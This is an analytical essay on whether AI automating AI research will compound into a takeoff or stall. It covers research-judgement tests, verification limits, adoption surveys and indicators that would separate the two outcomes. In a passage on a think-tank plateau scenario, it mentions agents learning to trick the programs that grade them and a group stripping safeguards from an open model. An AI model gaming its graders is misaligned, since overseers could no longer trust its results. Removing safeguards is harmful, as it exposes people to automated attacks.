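If people must always do a fixed share of the research, automating the rest speeds it up only once, and only up to a limit. For the loop to sustain itself, the human share has to keep shrinking. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) works out how fast it would have to shrink.

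The model separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work AI gets out of each chip on those tasks. Suppose efficiency improves without limit while capability stays the same, so that AI labour becomes practically free. Research capacity still cannot exceed

L / (1 − a)^(1/(1−σ))

where L is the number of human researchers, a is the share of tasks AI can do, and σ is now the elasticity of substitution between tasks. With σ at 0 and AI able to do half the tasks, the ceiling is twice the capacity of the people alone, as in Amdahl's law. With σ at 0.61, the paper's central value, the ceiling is about 6 times. If AI can do four fifths of the tasks, the two ceilings are 5 and about 62. Cheaper AI labour can bring research closer to its ceiling, but only new abilities can raise the ceiling.

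New abilities alone are not enough either. An AI system that learned to do every research task, but needed as many chips as before for each hour of work, would be a workforce of fixed size spread across more kinds of task. Research would speed up once, and then ideas would get harder to find while the workforce stayed the same size. In the model, the loop sustains itself only if efficiency and capability both improve fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of research.

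Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's time horizons. The model assumes AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer. The spread of task lengths in METR's test set then implies that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that AI could not do before. If people had to do half of all research, they would have to do 20% after one doubling and 8% after two. Tadepalli attributes a little under half of the growth in time horizons to software and the rest to added computing power.

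The loop needs a value above 1 to sustain itself. The estimate is 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) but only 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the plausible ranges. Both conditions held in 49% of them. Slow efficiency gains alone prevented an explosion in 37%, and a lack of new abilities alone did so in 7%. Tadepalli stresses that the 49% is not a probability. The model also leaves out the chips needed for experiments.

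These results suggest that human-only work is a less likely cause of a stall than slow progress in making AI cheaper to run. But they depend on the assumption that the longer a task takes a person, the harder it is for AI. An experienced researcher might choose a good problem in an afternoon, while a model that can finish a 27-hour programming task might still choose a bad one. The distribution of task lengths comes from 96 tasks that METR could time and score, so it is a weak guide to work that nobody knows how to score. Anthropic may have better data. It has divided its model research and development into 378 kinds of task, weighted by staff time, and rated how far AI has automated each. But it published only the totals, so Tadepalli could not use the ratings.

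Research would not necessarily stay slow if humans always had to do some of it. If AI never learned to do the last tenth, the same formula would cap research capacity at 10 times its original level with σ at 0, and at about 370 times with σ at 0.61. The loop would still fade eventually, but possibly after a very large increase in capacity.

### Tests of research judgement

Research judgement includes choosing problems, noticing when an approach has failed and deciding which results to trust. Outside the laboratories, people still make most judgements of this kind when they use AI. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise*, a June 2026 study by Anthropic, analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people usually decided what to do and left the method to Claude. People who knew more about the subject got more work from each instruction.

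Anthropic has also tested whether Claude can make the planning decisions. Its staff found 129 moments in real research sessions from January to March 2026 when a researcher took the work off course. They showed various Claude models each session up to that moment and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model's next step was better than the researcher's. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time. Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026, about 17 more cases than Opus 4.5.

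The researcher had made a poor choice in all of these cases, so a win rate above half does not mean that Claude has better judgement than the staff. Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong move, and the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If nine in ten of a researcher's moves were strong, replacing every move with Mythos Preview's suggestion would improve only about a quarter of the moves. Claude would be useful as a second opinion, but someone would have to judge when to follow its suggestions.

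The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence than either figure alone, because all the models faced the same situations. It suggests that judgement about the next step is improving. But nobody carried out the models' suggestions to see whether they worked, and a Claude judge may favour the way other Claude models reason.

In a longer test, which Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, which was to find a way for a weak model to supervise the training of a stronger one. The expected minimum was the weak model's own score, and the expected maximum was the strong model's score after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between those scores in about a week. The agents closed 97% after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing.

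The agents proposed the hypotheses, designed all the experiments and shared their findings with each other, which is much more than optimising a piece of code. They also had roughly ten times as many working hours as two people have in a week, and people had already chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells, possibly because the agents had found what worked for that score and those models. A researcher with good judgement might have noticed this.

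The results look quite different when people do not supply a score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions from two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One paper was about controlling the character a language model adopts, and the other was about detecting when the data in a table no longer resembles the data a model learned from. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate credits for chips to write a paper on each question. The original researchers then graded the agents' papers.

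They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including debugging the computers they rented and running hundreds of experiments, and had reviewed the literature. Both sets of researchers thought the starting hypotheses were reasonable, but problems began when the early experiments failed.

In the study of data tables, the agent tried and abandoned six approaches within fourteen hours, with about 110 hours left before the original deadline. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such method could work, which the human reviewer called "a huge leap". In the other study, the agent planned to spend 42 hours exploring three methods but settled on one after five hours. When AI reviewers repeatedly told the agents that their drafts were not good enough, the agents added caveats and made smaller claims, but neither looked for a new approach. Both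 finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Some of the organisers were also publicly sceptical that AI would soon improve itself without limit, which they disclose in the paper, and they released the reviews so that others could judge. A repeat of one study with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and its own software produced many of the same failures, so the choice of tools probably does not explain them. Stronger models have come out since, and Anthropic had deliberately limited the ability of its best model at the time, Fable 5, to do frontier AI research. The study is better evidence of which skills were missing in mid-2026 than of how long they will stay missing.

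Guesses about which skills will be hard for AI agents can be wrong. Before the experiments, nine of eleven collaborators expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of technical errors, but this did not happen.

The test results are reasonably consistent. AI does best when someone has defined success, fairly well at suggesting the next step, and worst when it must decide for itself whether a whole project is worth continuing. In *Research acceleration* (November 2026), OpenAI likewise found that coding agents sped up its research but performed unevenly.

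### Why checking matters

AI companies train models for mathematics and programming partly by reinforcement learning. The model tries a problem many times, a program checks each answer, and training adjusts the model to make successful attempts more likely. The program can check code by running a set of tests, and mathematics by comparing the answer with a known one or verifying each step of a proof. These checks take little computing power and almost always give the same result for the same answer, so a company can run them millions of times.

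Reliable checks also reduce the need for human data. A model that learns by imitation needs examples from people and has trouble getting far beyond them. If its work can be checked reliably, a model can produce its own examples and keep the ones that pass. One reader of Lambert's essay *Lossy self-improvement* argued for this reason that mathematics offers a nearly unlimited supply of useful training data, and that programming would follow.

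Checking an AI research idea is much slower. A model that runs checks one after another can get more than a thousand results in a day if each check takes a minute, but only 52 in a year if each is a week-long experiment.

Noise makes this worse, because two training runs with the same method can score differently by chance. If an improvement is half as large as the typical variation between runs, a researcher needs about 32 runs of each version to detect it by a common statistical standard. If the improvement is a tenth as large, the number rises to about 800. Many small improvements may be real but too expensive to confirm.

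Some judgements also can't be settled quickly by experiment. Reviewers of a paper, for example, often disagree. Kirgis and colleagues describe two trials, in 2014 and 2021, in which NeurIPS had separate committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. A model trained on such decisions would learn partly from chance and partly from what reviewers like to read.

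In Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, a blog post from April 2025, Lambert writes that training a language model, unlike playing Go, involves poking around in the data and acting on hunches. When his team built an open model called Tülu 3, it found that a small set of examples about following instructions also improved the model's mathematics. No score had led the researchers to this, and Lambert calls it a lucky find.

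People can get around this problem by turning an open question into one that can be scored, as Anthropic did with weak supervision, and leaving the rest to the agents. The difficult judgement then goes into designing the score. If a better score does not mean a better model, faster research will raise the score without improving the model.

Another way is to let AI do the judging. In the Kirgis study, the agents' AI reviewers found many of the same faults as the human experts, though the agents could not fix them. If AI can recognise good research before it can produce it, companies could train models on the reviewers' verdicts, much as they train them on software tests. But both papers in the study were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as reliable. The study therefore could not show whether the AI reviewers would recognise a good paper. The reviewers also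 listed fatal faults alongside many small ones without ranking them.

Skills learned on checkable problems may also carry over to other work. Anthropic's next-step test is modest evidence for this, since Claude improved at a task with no automatic check, though the test does not show why.

### Lambert's lossy loop

In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert accepts that AI is already improving AI, and expects this to bring a year or more of rapid progress. But he thinks friction reduces the gain from each turn of the loop, so in hindsight progress will look closer to linear than exponential.

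Lambert's main reason is that the research AI can automate is too narrow. An agent can lower a model's error on a fixed test, but users may not find the new model any more helpful. The best researchers make many ideas work together and watch many measures at once. Lambert estimates that more than 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training comes from the last 1 to 3% of performance, where improving one skill can easily damage another. He also remembers the excitement about AutoML, an earlier attempt to automate the design of AI models, but it never changed his job as a doctoral student.

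People are another source of friction. A researcher who manages three or four agents gains a lot, and some can keep thirty or forty busy, but Lambert doubts that many people could think of three or four hundred useful tasks a day. He expects AI managers to have the same problem. Companies also have to decide who gets chips, and he doubts that one would give billions of dollars' worth to AI researchers working alone.

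The last of these arguments seems the weakest, because executives already spend billions on the advice of human researchers and would probably do the same for AI systems with a better record. The argument about narrow research is much stronger, and the Kirgis study supports it. Lambert's expectations about speed have been less accurate. In April 2025 he predicted a lot of progress without an obvious acceleration, but METR has since concluded that Anthropic's pace has probably doubled.

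A reader who thinks a rapid explosion is likely replied to that earlier post, in which Lambert criticised *AI 2027*. In that scenario, automated programmers lead to automated researchers and then to an explosion. The reader pointed out that *AI 2027* does not treat automated coding as enough. It puts the gain from superhuman programmers at about 5 times, though the reader thought 3 was more likely. The larger gains come only once AI beats people at all of AI research, including the messy work with data. The scenario allows about five years for unaided human researchers to get from one stage to the other, and assumes that AI assistance will make this much shorter. To refute this, Lambert would have to show not just that research is messy, but that AI will not learn to handle the mess or that learning it will take much longer than five years of human work.

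In their essay for Anthropic, Favaro and Clark suggest that research taste may be one more skill that AI lacks for a time and then acquires, as it did with explaining jokes and reasoning about what other people believe. The comparison is encouraging but loose, because a person can tell at once whether an explanation of a joke is right, while it may take months to find out whether a research direction was a good choice.

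They also argue that progress would compound even without good taste. If setting directions is a single-digit percentage of the work and Claude does the rest, each researcher can steer far more of it. By Amdahl's law, a 5% human share would let research go at most 20 times as fast. That would transform the field, but the compounding would stop at that limit unless the human share kept falling.

Favaro and Clark add that great ideas such as the Transformer come years apart, and that most progress consists of scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. That may describe the daily work, but a few ideas can still account for most of the gains. Gundlach and colleagues credited most of the improvement in training efficiency up to 2023 to two changes, the Transformer and the corrected balance between model size and data. The second came from careful measurement of many training runs,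 a kind of work AI agents may soon do well. The Transformer was a new design, and no published test has yet shown whether an AI system could come up with its successor and recognise its value.

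## What would keep advancing if the loop stalled?

If AI research stalled at the end of 2026, people would still have models that can do far more than they currently use them for. How much the world changed after that would depend on the kind of stall.

In a plateau, the best models would stay at their late-2026 level, when they can often finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. Developers could still retrain them on recent events, which would keep them up to date without making them more capable.

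In input-paced progress, models keep improving as companies add chips and researchers, and AI's help with the research could still speed this up considerably. Burtsev simulated a loop that always stayed too weak to sustain itself. Compared with no feedback at all, it brought forward artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human abilities across the board) by about 2.7 years and superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by about 22 years. Both figures depend on the model's assumptions. The second is much larger because small savings compound over a long stretch of progress. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists bigger training runs and cooperation among many AI agents as separate routes to superintelligence, and both would remain open if the loop stalled.

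### Better products from the same model

Even if models plateau, the products people build on them could improve for years. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) collects examples of systems that got better while the underlying model stayed the same.

Some of these systems use more computing power on each answer. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, performed as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini after researchers gave it a better way to combine many attempts. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by writing 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text while working out its answers. Cheaper inference can therefore improve results too, because halving the cost of running a model lets a customer buy twice as many attempts for the same money.

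Others build a scaffold, the software around a model that gives it a memory, tools and a way to act. Google's Big Sleep gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, and in 2024 it became the first such agent to discover a previously unknown security flaw. In May 2026, Google reported that a few dozen agents had built an operating system for $916.92. Stephan Rabanser and colleagues noted in the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* that the instructions were thousands of lines long, that simple operating systems are common student projects, and that Google released neither the code nor the logs. The people who wrote the instructions may have contributed as much to the result as the model did.

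Companies can also train a model further for one job, using data its developer never had, such as the decades of records held by a hospital or an insurer. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would have.

These gains would not continue forever on a frozen model. Goemans and colleagues note that most systems built on leading models don't extend what AI can do, and that elaborate scaffolds help most when the model inside them is strong. If models plateaued, products would probably get noticeably better for several years, then improve less and less.

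Reorganising work takes longer. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), a study of ChatGPT use, compares AI with earlier general-purpose technologies, whose benefits came slowly as firms discovered uses for them and rearranged production. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) provides some evidence of this. Among large American companies that had built AI deeply into their business, profitability followed a J-curve, falling before it rose, but productivity hardly changed.

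A stall might even speed up adoption. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a firm that must decide when to commit to an AI system it cannot easily replace. If much better systems are on the way, the firm has a reason to run small trials and wait. The paper does not consider a stall, but its reasoning implies that some firms would stop waiting once they believed next year's model would be no better.

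### Security flaws and open mathematics problems

Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic's Mythos models search important software for security flaws, has already found more flaws than people can deal with. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical in the project's first weeks. The security firm VulnCheck later checked Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI and counted only 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026).

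Most of the benefit is therefore still to come, and it doesn't require a better model. A frozen Mythos could also check new code. The code-hosting site GitHub recorded about a billion code changes in 2025, and by mid-2026 it was recording 275 million a week.

Defenders might do better in a plateau than in input-paced progress. If they scanned a program thoroughly and fixed the flaws they found, an attacker with an equally good model would find few others. When models keep improving, each new one can find flaws that the last one missed, so defenders have to scan again. But a plateau would help only if the fixes arrived before attackers had equally good models. The best open models are only some months behind the frontier, and they would catch up if it stopped advancing.

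Mathematics has a similar backlog. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026) that the three were withdrawn over a sign error. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt.

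That is a success rate of about 9%, and nobody knows how far additional attempts would raise it. With twenty attempts at each problem, the model would solve about 85% of the list if every attempt at every problem had a 9% chance of success, but still only 9% if it could solve those problems reliably and the rest not at all. The result would probably fall between the two, well below 85%. The same model could also attempt problems from physics or engineering that nobody has given it yet.

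People would still have to make sense of the results. About 45% of the papers came with proofs that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026), and the rest have to be checked in other ways. A correct proof also doesn't show which of its ideas will be useful elsewhere. After an AI model helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, Terence Tao wrote *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) to explain it, and hundreds of new results need the same kind of explanation.

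A frozen model would eventually run out of problems it can solve. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the record rank of an elliptic curve (a measure of how rich its rational solutions are) from at least 29 to at least 32. The searches used a technique from 2006, according to *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (Quanta Magazine, November 2026). More searching might raise the record again, but it is still unknown whether ranks have a limit.

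### How much AI people use

The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they used AI in the last two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* reports that the share that said yes rose from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% by early October 2026. In computing and publishing, the share is above 60%, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) averages the six surveys up to early October and finds that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 23.3% of those with one to four.

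Longer comparisons are less reliable because the question has changed. Until November 2025, the Bureau asked only about using AI to produce goods or services. The share reporting such use rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025, and the broader question then immediately raised the share to about 18% (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*). Because of an executive order, the survey has called the technology "Super Intelligence" since 19 October 2026, which may confuse some respondents.

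A business counts as a user even if one employee asked a chatbot one question, so these figures are a poor measure of how much AI it uses. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it every day. If all of that 53% used it daily, the number of daily users would more than triple without a new model or any new users.

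Effects on profits are rarer still. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37%. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Sixty-nine percent of the firms used AI, but the executives averaged only an hour and a half a week with it. Nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

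Some direct evidence also suggests that AI can do more than people use it for. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) tested agents on work scenarios based on a US government list of job tasks. The agents could complete a larger share of the scenarios than people's use of AI would suggest. The size of this gap is uncertain because the data on use came from an older collection of chats and some of the tools in the test were simulated.

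Some of the gap would remain however long people had to adapt. A model that completes a task in a test may be too unreliable for the same task at a bank, and checking its work may take longer than doing the job by hand. The surveys support the claim that most firms have yet to work out where AI is worth using. Favaro and Clark write in their essay for Anthropic that companies can increasingly match the output of rivals that have ten times the staff, but there is no sign in the surveys that this is common.

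### Slow adoption is not a stall

The best-known account of slow adoption is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to transform the economy over decades. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products and adopting them, and different things limit how fast each can happen. For example, an agent that books travel has to learn to handle awkward exceptions, and Narayanan argued in Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* that much of this learning has to happen inside real organisations.

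Ajeya Cotra, who debated Narayanan there, asked whether models might learn such skills in areas with plenty of data and apply them elsewhere. That would shorten the delay, but it has not shortened it much so far, since adoption in 2026 grew steadily but remained shallow. The expected wave of layoffs did not come either, though *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs considers it only delayed.

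None of this means that AI research has stalled. When many people were disappointed by OpenAI's GPT-5, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warned in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that anyone who had moved towards their view for this reason might have misunderstood it. In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan wrote in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and the speed of human and organisational change to limit the effects.

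Narayanan's view of self-improving AI seems to have become more cautious. In a 2025 interview with O'Reilly, he said self-improvement would be no exception to the usual pattern of slow adoption. In a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, he said the framework is correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave self-improvement as the example. He still doubted that any laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. The newer position is easier to defend, but it also means we can learn little from slow adoption about whether AI research will accelerate.

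Slow adoption could still contribute to a stall by reducing the revenue that pays for new chips. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* points out that it would also give developers less real-world data for improving their models.

Epoch AI argues in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that an AI system able to do most jobs would be worth much more doing those jobs than doing research alone. It estimates that research and development produced only about 20% of the growth in American labour productivity since 1988, while about half came from giving workers more equipment and other capital. The United States also spends about 20 times as much on other labour as on research labour.

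If Epoch is right, most of the potential value could still be gained even if the loop stalled. But Epoch's argument is about AI that can do most jobs, which late-2026 models cannot. If models plateaued, the economy would gain only from the tasks that current models do well. Gaining the full benefit would require more input-paced progress, perhaps much more.

Epoch also expected AI to automate a large share of ordinary work before it could fully take over research. So far, AI has gone furthest in programming, mathematics and AI research, while most ordinary jobs have changed little. This may be because those three fields don't require laboratory work. Epoch judged that just 6 of 14 typical tasks of a medical scientist require only abstract reasoning, so its forecast may still hold for medicine.

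*The future of AI*, a set of five scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, includes a true plateau. In that scenario, high-quality data runs out, agents lose track of long tasks and learn to trick the programs that grade them, adoption takes years, and investors lose interest. Progress has nearly stopped by late 2026. The scenario has two possible endings. In one, called a "bright winter", cheap, familiar AI tools spread and people have time to adapt. In the other, a research collective strips the safeguards from an open model, and hackers use the uncensored versions for a wave of automated attacks.

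CFG was right about slow adoption and about coding agents becoming routine by mid-2026, but wrong about at least the date of the stall. METR found that time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, and companies worldwide were on course to spend more than $1 trillion on AI in 2026, according to CFi.CN's *高盛AI报告* (2026), a Chinese summary of Goldman Sachs's figures. A plateau could still begin later, but with much stronger models than CFG imagined. In CFG's scenario, the wave of attacks comes only after an unexpected breakthrough, but Glasswing suggests that late-2026 models might be enough to make one possible.

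### Harms and benefits in a stalled world

Job losses would continue after a stall. Goldman Sachs expects AI to displace about one worker in eleven, and finds that companies have historically delayed automation layoffs until downturns (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). By October 2026, companies had blamed AI for 208,000 job cuts, while building data centres had added 319,000 construction jobs. If a stall frightened investors, those construction jobs could disappear just as a recession gave other firms a reason to make the cuts they had put off. A stall could therefore eliminate more jobs in its first years than continued progress would.

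The speed of adoption matters as well as its extent. *Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) models displaced workers who queue for a limited number of retraining places. When the same amount of automation arrives in 30% of the time, the share of displaced workers who leave the labour force for good rises from 8% to 26%. A stall would help these workers only if firms continued to adopt AI gradually.

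Misuse would remain a danger too. Narayanan and Kapoor note that an attacker, unlike a bank or a hospital, can use a new model without reorganising anything first. Widespread use brings its own risks. Goemans and colleagues warn that if most organisations rely on one or two models, the same subtle flaw could appear everywhere, and that interacting agents could amplify a small fault in a financial market.

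Most of the benefits people could get from current models would also survive, including safer software, new mathematics and cheaper office work. But decades of scientific progress would not arrive in a few years. Even a takeoff could not deliver all of that progress so quickly because, as Favaro and Clark point out, nobody can learn what a drug does over decades of use without waiting, however intelligent they are.

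Sudden harms depend most on a takeoff. One company or country could get so far ahead that nobody could check its power, or AI systems could build several generations of successors before people understood the first. A plateau would rule out both. If inputs set the pace of progress, people could still build AI they cannot control, but they would have more time to study each model before the next one arrived.

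## What evidence would tell a stall from an approaching takeoff?

A stall and an approaching takeoff can look the same early on. In both cases, new models keep arriving, AI writes more of the code, and progress may even speed up for a while. METR's finding that Anthropic's pace has probably doubled is consistent with either.

### Davidson's three links

*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), published a week after METR's finding, splits the loop into three links. A better model supplies more research labour. More labour increases total research effort, which also depends on chips for experiments. More effort produces a better model, as measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index. On fixed hardware, the loop compounds only if the three links are strong enough in combination, so one very weak link can cause a stall even if the other two are strong.

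The link between better models and more research labour turned out much stronger than Davidson had thought. At Anthropic, a moderate rise in the index brought a large rise in the research labour that AI supplies. But the public evidence for its size is mostly staff polls, which can't show whether the next few points on the index will bring as much extra labour as the last few. If this link were failing, models would keep scoring higher while the researchers using them got hardly any more done. That could happen if the models' new skills were ones the researchers already had plenty of, such as faster coding for people with more code than they can check.

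Davidson made a smaller revision to the link from labour to total effort. Labour had grown faster than before and computing power had not, yet progress roughly doubled. This rules out the strictest bottleneck view, in which extra labour achieves almost nothing without extra chips. It does not rule out a chip shortage that takes effect later, which Davidson always considered more plausible. It also leaves open how much of the progress relied on algorithms that bring large gains only in ever larger training runs. Davidson counts METR's failure to find any bottleneck ahead as some evidence against that worry.

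Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives a reason to doubt that only labour sped up. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used for training as the cause. The compute used for research is a separate quantity, and a company whose researchers suddenly have more ideas to test has a strong incentive to buy more of it. Tadepalli uses a formula in which

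software progress is proportional to (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If labour alone rises fourfold, software progress goes about 2.1 times as fast. If research compute also rises fourfold, progress goes 4 times as fast, and labour accounts for only 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Allowing for extra research compute, Tadepalli finds that AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration, compared with METR's 80%.

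Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company's bill for compute and infrastructure was $433 million for the whole of 2023, but almost $10 billion for just the three months from July to September 2026. These are totals, so they don't show how much went to research or whether the research share grew faster than before.

If additional labour were no longer adding to research effort, researchers would get more done by any measure, but progress would stay at the same pace and finished code would wait for chips. Such a limit may become visible soon. An elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between labour and compute would cap software progress at about twice its old pace, and Cotra estimates that Anthropic's is already at 2 to 3 times. If it rose further without extra research compute, a bottleneck that strict would be very hard to defend.

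Davidson thinks the link from effort to better models is a little stronger than expected. Some of the recent speed-up came from each unit of effort achieving more, for example through reinforcement learning. But a new method may bring its largest gains early, and METR's data cover only about a year of faster progress. If this link were failing, the effort needed for each further point on the index would grow faster than the effort better models could supply.

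Davidson adds that anyone who doubts AI caused the speed-up should rate the link from effort to models as stronger, because something must have made progress faster. But if Anthropic bought more chips for experiments, as Tadepalli suggests, progress could have sped up without any of the three links getting stronger.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated that each additional point on the index must raise research effort by about 15% for the loop to sustain itself, which gives a rough target for the next model. A model five points better would have to double research effort. With research compute fixed, Tadepalli's formula implies that this takes about 3.5 times as much labour. At the lower estimate of 7% per point, the labour needed is a little under twice as much. So if Anthropic adopted a model five points better and its researchers got only 1.5 times as much done, the loop would not sustain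 itself under either estimate.

### Sooner automation or lasting acceleration?

Davidson changed his mind a lot after METR's result about how soon AI research will be fully automated. He now expects it sooner, because AI is better at research than he had realised and is improving faster. He changed his mind only moderately about whether progress will keep accelerating after full automation, and still thinks it could go either way.

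Even several years of clear acceleration before full automation would not prove that the acceleration will continue, because a company gets a temporary boost while it is automating its research. Each time AI takes over another kind of task, it removes a bottleneck and research speeds up. Once AI does every task, that boost ends and the pace depends on r, the returns to research effort.

Better evidence about the later period may come from the parts of research that AI already does alone, such as making a training program run faster, because the boost from replacing people is over there. Returns look good if each new model finds larger proportional gains than the last in the same time and on the same chips, and they are diminishing if each finds smaller ones. The comparison works only while the task has plenty of room for improvement, which rules out code already close to the limits of its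 hardware.

AI progress would still be fast in a stall that came after full automation. Davidson expects automation to make progress two to three times as fast, even if it never accelerates further, and doubts that society could handle that pace.

### What each outcome predicts

| Observation | If research is stalling | If the loop is compounding | Does it separate them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of software progress at constant compute | Levels off or slows | Keeps getting faster | Yes, better than any other sign |
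| Capability gained per unit of AI labour | Falls faster than the supply of AI labour grows | Rises, or falls more slowly than the supply grows | Yes |
| Share of research done without people | Stops short of 100%, or rises with no change in pace | Rises, and the pace rises too | Only when combined with the pace |
| Queues for experiments | Useful results per chip stay flat or fall | Useful results per chip rise | Length of the queue **fits both** |
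| Gains on work without clear answers | Fall further behind gains in code and mathematics | Catch up as AI takes over more of the judgement | Yes, but slowly |
| Internal models against public ones | Internal lead stays the same or shrinks | Internal lead grows | Only if release policy stays the same |
| Rising code output | Likely | Likely | **Fits both** |
| One large model jump | Possible, followed by the old pace | Possible, followed by further acceleration | **Fits both** |
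| Rising AI revenue and chip prices | Likely while adoption grows | Likely | **Fits both** |

Measuring the pace at constant compute requires separating better software from bigger training runs. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) combines the two in a quantity called effective compute. The growth in effective compute between an older model and a newer, better one is how many times as much compute the older model's developers would have needed to match the newer model with the algorithms of their time, given about three months to adapt to the larger scale. Dividing this factor by the actual growth in compute gives the contribution of software.

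Suppose a company's effective compute grows twelvefold in a year while its training compute grows fourfold. Software accounts for the remaining factor of 3. The next year, training compute only doubles. If effective compute grows eightfold that year, its growth has slowed, but software's contribution has risen to a factor of 4. If effective compute grows fourfold, software's contribution has fallen to a factor of 2, which would be a sign of a stall.

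These estimates are imprecise. Epoch AI warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions used to measure software progress could change the estimates by nearly a factor of ten. It also suggests that better data, rather than better algorithms, may account for most of the progress. Changes from year to year, measured with the same method, are therefore more informative than the estimate for any one year.

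It is normal for each hour of AI labour to yield fewer useful improvements over time. The decline becomes a warning sign when a company's agents do much more work than the year before but the total number of useful improvements stays flat. Long queues of experiments are harder to interpret. They may mean that chips are scarce, or only that ideas have become easy to produce, as they have at Anthropic.

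One jump, such as Claude Mythos Preview's, is weak evidence about whether a takeoff is approaching. Anthropic's index had been rising by about 15.5 points a year. If the trend changed at Claude Opus 4.5, the index then rose by 28.8 points a year, or 1.86 times as fast. If the trend changed one model later, at Opus 4.6, the index rose by 67.4 points a year, more than four times as fast. Both estimates use the same data, and Mythos Preview accounts for most of the difference between them.

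In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (May 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd considered four explanations for that jump. First, it might have been a fluke, or Anthropic catching up on tests where it had lagged. Second, Anthropic might have increased its training compute by an unusual amount, since Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models. Third, AI might have learned general skills that help with any long task. Fourth, AI might have made Anthropic's researchers work three times as fast. Todd thought the first two most plausible and proposed watching whether the next one or two major models were also above the trend. METR has since found that unreleased models were above it.

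Todd also proposed watching revenue and the price of computing power. If AI workers become very valuable, companies should pay more for the chips that run them. Computing prices had been falling by about 30% a year, but had risen by 30% in the four months before Todd wrote. The revenue of the leading companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. But both figures would also rise if customers found new uses for existing models, and this could continue long after research had stalled.

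### Experiments and company data

Ho and Whitfill's proposed experiments address the two links Davidson is least sure about. If teams given four times the chips in the test with random compute budgets find nearly four times as many improvements, chips are the main limit and more AI labour would add little. A company could also randomly vary how much AI help each team gets while holding the chips fixed, which would measure the value of that labour directly. If the other experiment showed that small training runs reliably predict which methods work in large ones, a fixed supply of chips would be a much smaller obstacle.

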